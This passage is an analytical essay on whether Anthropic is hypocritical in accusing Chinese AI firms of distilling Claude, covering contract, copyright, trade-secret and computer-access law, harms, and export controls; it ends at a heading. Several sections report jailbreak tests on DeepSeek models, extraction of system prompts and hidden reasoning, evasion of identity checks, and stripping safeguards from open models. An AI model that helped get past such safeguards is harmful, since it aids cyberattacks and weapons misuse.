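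Anthropic's position is more consistent if it relies on the other point its lawyer raised, that Reddit has only alleged a bargain. A Claude customer opens an account, accepts the terms and usually pays, and in return gets answers that Anthropic would otherwise withhold. Reddit shows most of its pages to anyone who visits, and says that Anthropic accepted the user agreement each time an Anthropic bot visited. American courts are wary of contracts formed merely by visiting a website. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a shopper to terms linked on the page, because the seller had not done enough to bring them to his attention. On this view, a company may train on whatever people publish openly but must keep the promises it makes to get access to other material.

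This defence covers much of Anthropic's scraping, because many websites had no terms about AI and many had no terms at all. It is much weaker for Reddit in the second half of 2024. By July Anthropic was saying publicly that it had put Reddit on a block list, and Reddit says it had told Anthropic directly that scraping broke the user agreement. A company with lawyers that keeps visiting after such a warning can't easily argue that it didn't notice the terms.

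Some distillers could use the same defence. A Chinese developer that bought answers from an independent reseller could say that it never made an agreement with Anthropic either. It would probably have known that Anthropic objected, just as Anthropic knew that Reddit objected, if Reddit's account is correct. The fraud that got the reseller its accounts would still count against the developer if the developer knew about it.

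Judging the dispute by contract terms also favours people who had reason to write them. Anthropic drafted its terms knowing that competitors might train on Claude's answers. It broke no promise to someone who posted an essay on a personal website in 2012, but only because it could use the essay without agreeing to any terms. That writer had no warning of AI training, and the lack of a clause against it is poor evidence that they would have agreed to it.

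## Does the law protect a model's answers as it protects books?

US law protects books much more strongly than a model's answers. A novelist can sue anyone who copies her book, including people who never agreed to any terms, but Claude's answers probably have no copyright. Apart from breach of contract, Anthropic's best claims against the companies it accused concern how they obtained Claude's answers, and it has little legal basis for objecting to the training itself.

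### Why Claude's answers probably have no copyright

American copyright covers original works by human authors. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the leading case on AI, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing his image-making program as its only author. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in 2025 because an author must be human. Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The US Copyright Office considers writing a prompt generally not enough.

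*AI distillation and the law*, published by Monash University's Monash Lens in Australia, concludes that if nobody holds copyright in a model's answers, training another model on them doesn't infringe copyright. A distiller would then be in a better position than Anthropic was in *Bartz*, where it needed fair use to excuse copying books.

The expense of building Claude doesn't affect whether copyright protects its answers. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a publisher could copy listings from a telephone company's directory. The Court held that copyright requires originality, however much work went into collecting the names and numbers.

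Copyright also doesn't cover ideas, systems or methods. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a court refused to protect the menu commands of a spreadsheet program because they were a "method of operation". Monash Lens argues that a model's way of reasoning is much more like a method of operation than like a novel. Even if Anthropic's staff had written every answer themselves, copyright would cover only the wording, but the Chinese companies mainly wanted the skill behind it.

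Some scholars think machine-made text can have an author. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, cites Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, who argued in 2019 that a person who trains a machine, or one who asks it for a work, is often involved enough to count as the work's author. Anthropic might own some rights in its model's answers if courts treated the trainer as the author, but the distiller might own the answers it requested if courts chose the person who asked. The Beijing Internet Court took roughly the latter view in 2023, when it gave a user copyright in a picture he had made with an AI program by choosing the prompts and settings.

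Anthropic has largely given up its own copyright claim to Claude's answers, because its terms assign whatever rights it has in them, "if any", to the customer. The terms that took effect in 2025 make this assignment subject to the customer's compliance with them, so a company that opened accounts to train a rival model may never have received those rights. This helps Anthropic only if copyright protected the answers in the first place.

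Variant considers two less direct arguments. Anthropic could say that Claude's answers derive from its parameters, much as a film derives from a novel, so that copying the answers infringes its rights in the parameters. But an automated process sets the parameters, so they raise the same problem of human authorship. Anthropic could instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. The answers don't reveal that selection, though, and most of the data belongs to other people, some of whom are suing Anthropic.

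The clearest copyright in Claude's answers may belong to writers whose books it can reproduce. Researchers got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to reproduce nearly all of a Harry Potter novel. If a distiller collected that text and trained on it, J.K. Rowling could object on copyright grounds, but Anthropic couldn't.

### Can repeated questions take a trade secret?

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Claude's parameters and Anthropic's training methods almost certainly qualify, but a distiller sees neither. Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a fairly acquired product to work out how it was made.

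Trade secret law does not allow competitors to use "improper means", which federal law defines to include misrepresentation. A company that paid for Claude under its own name and studied the answers would therefore be much safer than one that used thousands of false identities.

The best precedent for Anthropic is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). Compulife kept a database of life insurance prices and let anyone look up a quote on its website. A competitor used a bot to collect millions of quotes. The trial judge thought this could not be misappropriation because each quote was public, but a federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled that taking so many with a bot could be improper even if taking a few by hand was not. Compulife won when the case went back for another decision, and the appeals court upheld that result in 2024.

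Collecting insurance quotes resembles distillation in method, but less in what the competitor obtained. Enough quotes together reproduce the database, which was the secret, but sixteen million of Claude's answers don't reproduce its parameters. Anthropic would have to argue that answers collected on this scale are a substitute for the secrets behind them, and Variant says no court has accepted that argument.

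Anthropic may have a better argument over Claude's reasoning. It withholds the full reasoning traces from customers, and it accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct them. The traces are closer to a conventional secret than the answers Anthropic sells to the public. But Moonshot would presumably reply that reconstructing them from the answers is reverse engineering, so Anthropic would still need to rely on the fake accounts.

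*OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, filed in Massachusetts in 2025, may provide some guidance. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, alleges that a competitor used false medical credentials to extract its system prompts, the hidden instructions for how a model should behave. A system prompt is specific text that a company can keep secret, so even a win for OpenEvidence wouldn't establish that a model's general abilities can be a secret.

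### Did the fake accounts break computer-access law?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, forbids people to access a computer without authorisation. It doesn't restrict what they do with answers they were allowed to get. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not violate the Act when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. A Claude customer who sells saved answers to a distiller probably doesn't violate it either, even if the sale breaks Anthropic's terms.

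A developer that returns after a ban, however, may be liable. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. Anthropic could make a similar case against a developer that opened new accounts each time it lost the old ones. It would have to show that the same developer was behind the accounts, which is harder when a reseller mixes that developer's requests with other people's.

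Anthropic would also have to prove at least $5,000 in losses of a kind the Act recognises. Some courts require damage connected with the computers themselves, while others accept the cost of investigating an intrusion and strengthening defences. The answers' value to a rival might not be enough on its own, even if it far exceeded $5,000.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act favours Anthropic's web scraping over the alleged distillation. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Act, because pages open to everyone require no authorisation. Anthropic could rely on that decision for most of what its crawler collected, but a distiller using banned accounts could not.

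The Digital Millennium Copyright Act also forbids breaking the technical locks on copyrighted works. Reddit could use that law against SerpApi because people had written the posts behind the lock. To use it, Anthropic would again have to show that Claude's answers are copyrighted.

### Is it unfair competition?

Anthropic's complaint that rivals gained Claude's abilities quickly and cheaply resembles one the Associated Press made during the First World War. The International News Service was copying Associated Press reports from early editions and public bulletin boards, then selling the news to its own newspapers. Although nobody could hold copyright in the facts, the Supreme Court ruled for the Associated Press in 1918 because its competitor was trying to "reap where it has not sown".

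That principle would suit Anthropic well, but little of it remains. The decision rested on a kind of federal judge-made law that the Supreme Court abandoned in 1938. Some states kept a version, but later courts mostly limited it to news and similar time-sensitive information. Copyright law preempts much of the rest. The principle would also be uncomfortable for Anthropic, since writers whose books it pirated could say that the company had reaped where it had not sown.

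California's unfair competition statute covers "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, so Anthropic could base a claim on false identities and stolen payment cards as well as copying. Under the statute, a court can mainly stop the conduct or order money returned, but it cannot award ordinary damages. A claim for unjust enrichment would also need to rest on more than copying. A judge dismissed one that authors brought against Meta over books it had used for training, because they had alleged only unauthorised copying.

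Anthropic could also claim trespass, as Reddit did against it, but it would struggle to show that paid requests had harmed its servers, because it sells the service of answering them. Patents fit better in principle because they protect how inventions work, including training methods. But an applicant has to publish the method, and AI developers generally prefer secrecy.

### Has any AI company sued over distillation?

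No AI developer appears to have sued another over distillation by early December 2026. Kanchwala reported in June, in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*, that Anthropic had taken its complaint about Alibaba to American legislators. Copyright owners have been much more willing to sue. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* describes a claim for nearly $50 million over 274 songs that Presley recorded.

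Variant offers a practical reason for the difference. The developers most willing to use fake accounts are often in countries that won't enforce an American judgment, so Anthropic could win and collect nothing. That is a plausible reason not to sue DeepSeek, but a less convincing one for Alibaba, which does business around the world. Anthropic may also be reluctant to sue because the law is untested. If a judge ruled that training on a rival's answers is lawful, other companies could do it openly.

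### The legal notes that trained a rival

The closest copyright case involves an AI company that copied a competitor's work to train its own product. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Anyone can copy the opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in the headnotes.

Ross Intelligence set out to build a service that would answer legal questions in plain language. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use*, Ross asked for a licence to use Westlaw's content, and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, refused. Ross then hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question, usually adapted from a Westlaw headnote, and several passages from court opinions, which the writers labelled great,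 good, topical or irrelevant. Those labelled "great" were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to that headnote. Ross's program learned from these examples which passages answered a question, and then searched about ten million opinions for its customers.

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. The judge, Stephanos Bibas, left most of the dispute for a jury in 2023, then changed his mind. In February 2025 he rejected Ross's fair use defence and found that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes (Bibas, 2025, *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc*). Ross had closed in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, but it appealed.

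On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, upheld the ruling. It was the first decision by an American appeals court on fair use in AI training. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court found the headnotes original because the editors had to choose which points mattered and how to express them. Ross had used the headnotes to build a direct competitor.

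Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* how the court weighed fair use. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because it used them only in training. The court thought this made little difference because both Westlaw and Ross used headnotes to help people find the law, which made Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Google had been allowed to copy whole books for a search tool, but that tool served a different purpose from reading the books.

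Ross also cited cases such as *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), in which a court let the games company Accolade copy a console's software to learn how to make compatible games. The Third Circuit replied that Accolade had needed to copy the software, whereas Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions, and that "ease is not a justification for copying". The headnotes were largely factual and already published, which slightly favoured Ross, but the harm to Westlaw's market counted heavily against Ross.

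Ross's attempts to get into Westlaw resemble the conduct described in Anthropic's accusation. Ross tried to use the login of a law firm that had invested in it, after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms. One employee posed as a solo lawyer when asking about an account, and another used a student account without revealing his employer. The court said that if good faith still matters in fair use, this conduct weighed against Ross.

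### Which side does the Ross ruling help?

Ross's conduct closely resembles the alleged distillation. Both Ross and the Chinese companies wanted to train a competing product on a rival's work, and both allegedly used false identities to get it. If Claude's answers were copyrighted, Anthropic could cite *Ross* to argue that training a rival coding model on them isn't fair use. But Thomson Reuters could sue because human editors had written the headnotes. Without a copyright in Claude's answers, Anthropic's infringement claim would fail before a court considered fair use.

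The people suing Anthropic don't have that problem. Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is bad news for companies like Anthropic. Madigan was writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. The article's most useful point for authors is that copying doesn't gain a new purpose merely because it happens during training. The remark about ease also recalls Amodei's wish to avoid a "slog" over licences.

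Anthropic has good replies. Before the appeal, Jahner (2026) pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's program did not generate text, relied on less creative material than novels, and competed much more directly with its source. Few people subscribe to Claude instead of buying a novel. Judge Alsup had already found that training Claude on books served a very different purpose from reading them, and the Third Circuit's decision doesn't bind courts in California. The decision is more dangerous to Anthropic where Claude does the same job as the work it learned from, for example by supplying song lyrics that publishers license to websites.

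Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection is stronger for a one-sentence summary of a legal rule than for a novel. Lawyers expect other AI cases to test the decision soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

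For now, *Ross* helps Anthropic's opponents more than Anthropic legally. But it treats training a direct substitute as worse than training something with a different purpose, which gives Anthropic a principled reply to the hypocrisy charge. Anthropic can make that argument in public even though it probably couldn't win a copyright case with it.

### Does the law reverse Anthropic's ranking?

Anthropic defends its own training on books as fair use and calls its competitors' distillation illicit, but copyright law is stricter about copying books than about copying a model's answers. Under that law, a developer probably needs no defence for copying Claude's answers, but it does need one for copying books. If that defence fails, the developer can owe damages for each work without the author having to prove any loss.

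Copyright in a book also binds everyone who later copies it, but Anthropic has no comparable right over Claude's answers. Variant points out that American companies can train on the answers of open Chinese models without dealing with Anthropic, and says Thinking Machines, an American AI company, did this for its Inkling model. If one of those Chinese models had learned from Claude, Anthropic would have almost no legal way to stop the American company from benefiting.

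The AI experts who rejected Washington's accusation of theft against Moonshot made a version of this argument. Variant, which wants distillation to remain available as a check on the leading developers, goes further and says that Anthropic's post treats a competitor's distillation "as illicit by its nature". That description isn't quite fair, because Anthropic called distillation a legitimate method and complained about fraudulent accounts as well as training. Variant thinks Anthropic would have a strong claim over such accounts.

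The reversal is therefore convincing when a company buys answers honestly and trains on them, because that company has at most broken a contract, while Anthropic copied millions of books that other people owned. It is less convincing when a company used stolen cards or came back under false names after a ban, because fraud is unlawful whether or not anyone owns the answers. Downloading pirated books is also an unlawful way to get training data. It has cost one company $1.5 billion, and no company has yet paid that much for opening fraudulent accounts.

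## Who was harmed, and how badly?

Copyright law protects authors more strongly than it protects Anthropic, but that doesn't show who suffered more. Authors lost sales and perhaps licence fees, and AI-written text may take some of their readers. Anthropic faces cheaper competition, though experts disagree about how much distillation contributed to it. Anthropic's most serious claims are about harm to the public, and they don't depend on how the company obtained its own training data.

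### What authors and websites lost

The most certain loss, and the smallest, is the sale of one copy of each book Anthropic pirated, since it needed only one. At an assumed $15 a copy, the 482,460 works in the *Bartz* settlement would have cost about $7 million, and authors would have received only a small share of that.

Permission to train on a book can cost much more than a copy. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a deal in which an AI company would pay $5,000 per book for three years' use, with author and publisher splitting the money equally. At that rate, licensing the works in the settlement would have cost Anthropic about $2.4 billion. Anthropic could probably have negotiated a lower price for so many books, and some authors would have refused at any price.

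Judges have been reluctant to count those missing fees as harm. Alsup held that copyright did not entitle authors to a market in training licences, and Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court agreed two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a possible fee, so if courts counted that fee as harm, the owner would win this point in every fair use case. That is a good reason for a court to leave the fee out, but a writer who would have sold permission is still worse off because Anthropic didn't ask.

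Chhabria took another kind of harm more seriously. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but thought the authors had neglected their best argument, which he called market dilution. A language model can produce an endless supply of novels and articles that together compete with a book for readers, even if none of them copies it. He expected this competition to do little damage to famous writers and more to ordinary romances and spy novels, and worried that it might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

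Alsup had dismissed the same concern by comparing it with a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write. Chhabria thought the comparison failed because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny "fraction of the time and creativity" that writing them would otherwise take. The authors lost because they had offered almost no evidence of dilution, while Meta's expert had found no effect on sales of their books. Dilution is also hard to attribute to any one act of copying, because a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could flood the market too, though its novels might be worse.

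Websites can lose visitors as well as fees. Reddit, which got no licence fee from Anthropic, told investors in 2024 that its data licences were worth $203 million over two to three years. Many other sites depend on advertising, so they need visitors. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, calculated in June 2025 that Anthropic's crawlers fetched about 70,000 pages for every visitor Claude sent back. The true imbalance is probably smaller, because Cloudflare can't tell where visits from some apps came from. The ratio also doesn't show how many people would have visited the sites if Claude hadn't answered their questions.

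### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic's complaint about fast, cheap copying sounds much like Chhabria's concern about authors. If cheap competition counts as harm to Anthropic, it should also count as harm to novelists. Anthropic can fairly argue that a rival coding model is a closer substitute for Claude than Claude is for a novel, but that difference affects only the size of the harm.

Investors disagree about what distillation means for Anthropic. In *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Jay Ritter, an expert on IPOs, said the Alibaba accusation might make the company look strategically important to the United States. But he thought investors would worry more about its future profits, since they might doubt that it could defend its lead. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, compared Claude to a new car and its imitators to used ones.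 He thought American businesses would keep paying extra for Claude because they did not yet trust Chinese models.

Anthropic has prospered so far despite the copying, though it might have earned more without it. In October 2026 it published its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company was profitable, had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and had $131 billion on hand. Growth slowed in the third quarter, though Mowshowitz believed it was picking up again. His main takeaways concern finances, control of the company and its plan to use AI to improve its own AI, not distillation.

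### How much did distillation help the Chinese companies?

Nathan Lambert tried to estimate the benefit soon after the February accusation, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion. He compared this with the roughly 20 billion tokens of example answers used in the later training of Olmo 3, an open American model he had worked on. He thought Moonshot and MiniMax's combined data could meaningfully improve a model at that stage, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" effect.

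Lambert thought Anthropic was right to be concerned, but he didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' later training. Working out how to use Claude's answers in training is a research problem in itself, and researchers have often found that training on a particular model's answers makes the new model worse. In reinforcement learning, most of the computing goes into generating the new model's own attempts, which a developer can't collect from Claude.

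In a later article, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued that the benefit of distillation was shrinking as reinforcement learning came to account for more of a model's final performance. He still expected distillation to be very useful when a developer enters a new field where American models are far ahead, such as advanced physics. A few good answers can get the student model started, but much work remains. He also thought Fable had probably contributed nothing to Kimi K3, because the two were released too close together.

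Lambert's February estimate covered much smaller campaigns than Anthropic later reported. Anthropic said Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. At the exchange lengths Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. His February conclusion is therefore a poor guide to what Alibaba gained, though the larger numbers don't make his reasoning wrong.

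Anthropic has since published its own measurement, for which it trained models on Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent and one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The difference, equivalent to 43 problems, shows why distillers try to get at the reasoning that Anthropic hides, but not how well the model would have done without any training on Claude's output.

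People with a stake in the answer make the strongest claims about distillation's total effect. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the same article, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The AI researcher beren, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), similarly thinks answers from leading models are a fantastic starting point for reasoning but "far from being the primary driver" of Chinese progress.

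The best test of how much the companies relied on distillation would be to cut them off. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had reduced the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The next month, a source told Reuters that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model partly because of safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests Zhipu relied on distillation to some extent. But the claim comes from one anonymous person, and on 23 November Zhipu released another model, built on an existing one, that it said matched much larger systems.

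Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted this kind of temporary setback and expected it to hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data. That would make distillation more valuable to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax than to Alibaba, even though Alibaba collected the most. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money on particular skills, especially coding, but it probably hasn't been the main source of their progress.

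### Did the Chinese companies at least pay?

Panda and other critics said the Chinese companies were better than Anthropic because they paid for what they took. A 2026 investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, suggests that Anthropic often received much less than its normal price, or nothing. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, she found that resellers offered Claude for as little as 10 per cent of the official price and advertised openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao.

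The resellers kept prices low in several ways. Some registered accounts in bulk to collect free credits, for which Anthropic receives no money. Others divided a $200 monthly subscription among dozens of users. Some bought accounts with stolen card details, so the cardholder or a bank may reclaim the payment. When Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie, the resellers recruited people in poorer countries to pass the checks.

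Several Chinese developers told Qian that the resellers' real business was saving customers' requests and Claude's answers and selling them as training data. Programmers send private code to Claude, so their employers may be victims too. Anthropic alleged in its September report that distillers had bought such transcripts, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). A company that buys a transcript to train on pays the reseller, and Anthropic gets nothing for that second use.

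Some resellers also cheated their customers by substituting cheaper models. Researchers at CISPA, a German computer security centre, audited 17 of these services. The "Gemini 2.5" sold by one of them scored 37 per cent on a medical test, while the real model scored nearly 84 per cent. A developer who bought "Claude" answers to train a model may therefore have trained it partly on another model's answers.

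*Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* points out that Qian relied largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, and she did not trace the three companies' payments. Anthropic's account also partly supports the critics. The company says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by refusing trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, and that developers have an incentive to ignore distillers because they are paying customers. If that traffic averaged $10 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would be worth $10 million. Some distillers did pay Anthropic, even if others used stolen cards.

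Anthropic paid for some of its training data too, but when it bought and scanned second-hand books, the money went to booksellers and the authors got none of it. A distiller that buys access honestly, rather than with stolen cards, can say in its defence that it paid the company whose work it uses, even if it ignores the ban on training rivals. Anthropic can't say the same about those authors.

### Does releasing the models repay the public?

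The critics' argument about open-weight models is better supported. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China reported in November, after a joint investigation, that American companies, from start-ups to some of the largest, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The committees considered this adoption a danger, but it is also evidence of a benefit.

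Rival developers also benefit. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* explains that Thinking Machines trained Inkling partly on text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. One of Lambert's readers noted that Chinese companies also publish papers describing their methods, which Anthropic's staff can use.

But a free model doesn't repay the particular people whose work went into it. When Moonshot publishes a model that learned from Claude, a novelist whose book helped to train Claude gets only the same chance to download it as everyone else. Free access may not last, either. The committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. They suspect a strategy of making businesses dependent before charging them. Whatever the motive, people can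 keep the models they have already downloaded.

### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

In February Anthropic argued that distillation endangers the public because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could then help someone develop a biological weapon or attack computer systems. The loss of safeguards is plausible because a company distilling Claude for its coding skill collects successful answers and has little use for refusals. Anthropic also runs separate programs that check requests and answers for danger, and a copied model doesn't acquire those by training on Claude's text.

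*Imprinting* found that some caution can pass from teacher to student, so the student won't necessarily be reckless. Its developer can also add safeguards. It therefore matters whether the Chinese developers did so, and tests of DeepSeek's models are not encouraging. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, used a common jailbreaking technique to word overtly malicious requests so that they might get past the models' safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

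Distillation may not be to blame for that weakness. In January 2025 Cisco tried 50 harmful prompts on an earlier version of R1, and the model blocked none of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to block 36 per cent, but Llama 3.1, Meta's own open-weight model, failed to block 96 per cent. Neither test compared a model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them. The results show that DeepSeek released models with poor safeguards, which a developer can do without distilling anything.

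Zhipu, which Anthropic did not accuse in February, is a more worrying example. Anthropic says Zhipu distilled leading American models' ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

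Releasing a model openly makes this danger harder to contain. Anthropic's September report describes criminals and suspected state-sponsored groups using Claude in cyber operations, so Claude's safeguards don't stop all misuse. But Anthropic could shut down those operations, whereas Zhipu can't ban someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer. That would be true even if Zhipu had developed every ability independently, but distillation adds to the danger by helping such models arrive sooner.

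The risk of military use is similar. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites the Jamestown Foundation, which found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts show demand for capable Chinese models, but they don't show that training on Claude's answers was what made DeepSeek's models useful to the military.

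These harms don't depend on whether Anthropic treated authors fairly. If a distilled model helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the damage to the hospital is no smaller because Claude was trained on pirated novels. Just Security adds that authors can pursue Anthropic in court while the government acts for its own reasons.

### Does distillation undermine export controls?

Anthropic claims both that distillation lets Chinese developers catch up despite export controls and that it requires advanced chips. The first claim implies that restricting chips is not enough, while the second implies that tighter controls would limit distillation. Both can be true, because buying a model's answers can replace some but not all of the computing a developer needs.

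Lambert's analysis supports both parts. He describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since Anthropic's computers produce the answers. A Chinese company can get into a banned API much more easily than it can smuggle and install tens of thousands of chips, but it still has to train its own model on those answers. He thinks restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation, which he considers almost impossible to prevent entirely.

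The chip shortage seems to matter. According to The Business Times, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing abroad. That supports Anthropic's case for controls, but it also suggests that the Chinese companies depend heavily on computing and can't take the lead just by copying. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic was still citing distillation in July to argue for tighter controls.

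Current export controls don't directly cover the conduct Anthropic complained about. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of them, told Osmonbekov that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model". A government can restrict the chips a distiller needs, but it would need a different rule to stop the distiller from querying Claude.

### Is Anthropic trying to limit competition?

Anthropic would benefit commercially from such a rule. Lambert's May essay, *The Distillation Panic*, called "distillation attacks" a dangerous term because he thought it confused a standard training technique with abuse such as false identities and jailbreaking. According to a summary by the blogger bayesiansapien (2026), Lambert believed this confusion was leading politicians towards measures aimed at American companies that build on Chinese models. One reader of his newsletter went further, saying that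 Anthropic was really asking "let us write the rule" and was using China to win support for a contract clause that restricts everyone.

The clause covers far more than Chinese companies. Lambert recalls that American academics and open-model developers worried about similar terms in 2022 and 2023, though the worry faded when AI companies took no action against smaller developers. Sequoia Capital points out that American competitors can train on open Chinese models but not on Claude's answers. The ban therefore steers honest competitors towards Chinese models and does little to stop a company willing to use false accounts.

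Anthropic's safety argument justifies only part of what its terms forbid. It is a good reason to act against fraudulent accounts, and perhaps against copying a model's ability to attack computers, but not to stop a small American company from openly paying for Claude's answers and using them to train a harmless writing assistant. That restriction mainly protects Anthropic's business. Anthropic has a legitimate interest in doing that, but authors have the same interest in protecting their own business.

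### What Washington has done

By early December 2026 the US government had done more to warn about distillation than to punish it. After the White House memorandum in April, Commerce Department officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, as AsiaOne reported. The Chinese side defended distillation as a normal technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. The security agencies' advisory followed in September.

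Just Security had proposed putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, then imposing financial sanctions if the distillation continued. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had taken no such action over distillation. Zhipu was already on the list, but for helping to modernise China's military. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that companies' own defences might reduce the need for the government to step in.

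The administration acted more firmly on computing. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for large amounts of computing on advanced American chips in foreign data centres, a route Chinese companies had used to avoid the export controls. In January, however, the administration had made it easier for Chinese buyers to get permission for some advanced chips.

Of the several bills Congress has considered, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would address distillation most directly. It had not passed by mid-November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to adopt it. The Remote Access Security Act, which was in committee in June, would extend export controls to technology that foreigners use through the cloud. In October, two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban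 federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The House committees' November report recommended sharing information about threats, imposing costs on illicit distillation and building American open-weight models.

The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The ban would also cover models substantially derived from theirs, including by distillation. If that becomes law, an American developer that trained its model on answers from Moonshot's Kimi might be unable to sell it to the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms would still forbid the developer to use Claude's answers to train a competing model.

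## What does a charge of hypocrisy prove, and does it matter who makes it?

People who call Anthropic a hypocrite may mean that its accusation is false, that it has no right to make it, or that its principles contradict each other. Each claim needs different evidence. Anthropic's piracy of millions of books is hardly evidence of whether DeepSeek used fake accounts, but it does affect whether Anthropic has the right to complain about other companies' methods. Whether its principles conflict depends on what they are, and Anthropic seems never to have stated one that covers both practices.

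### Does hypocrisy make the accusation false?

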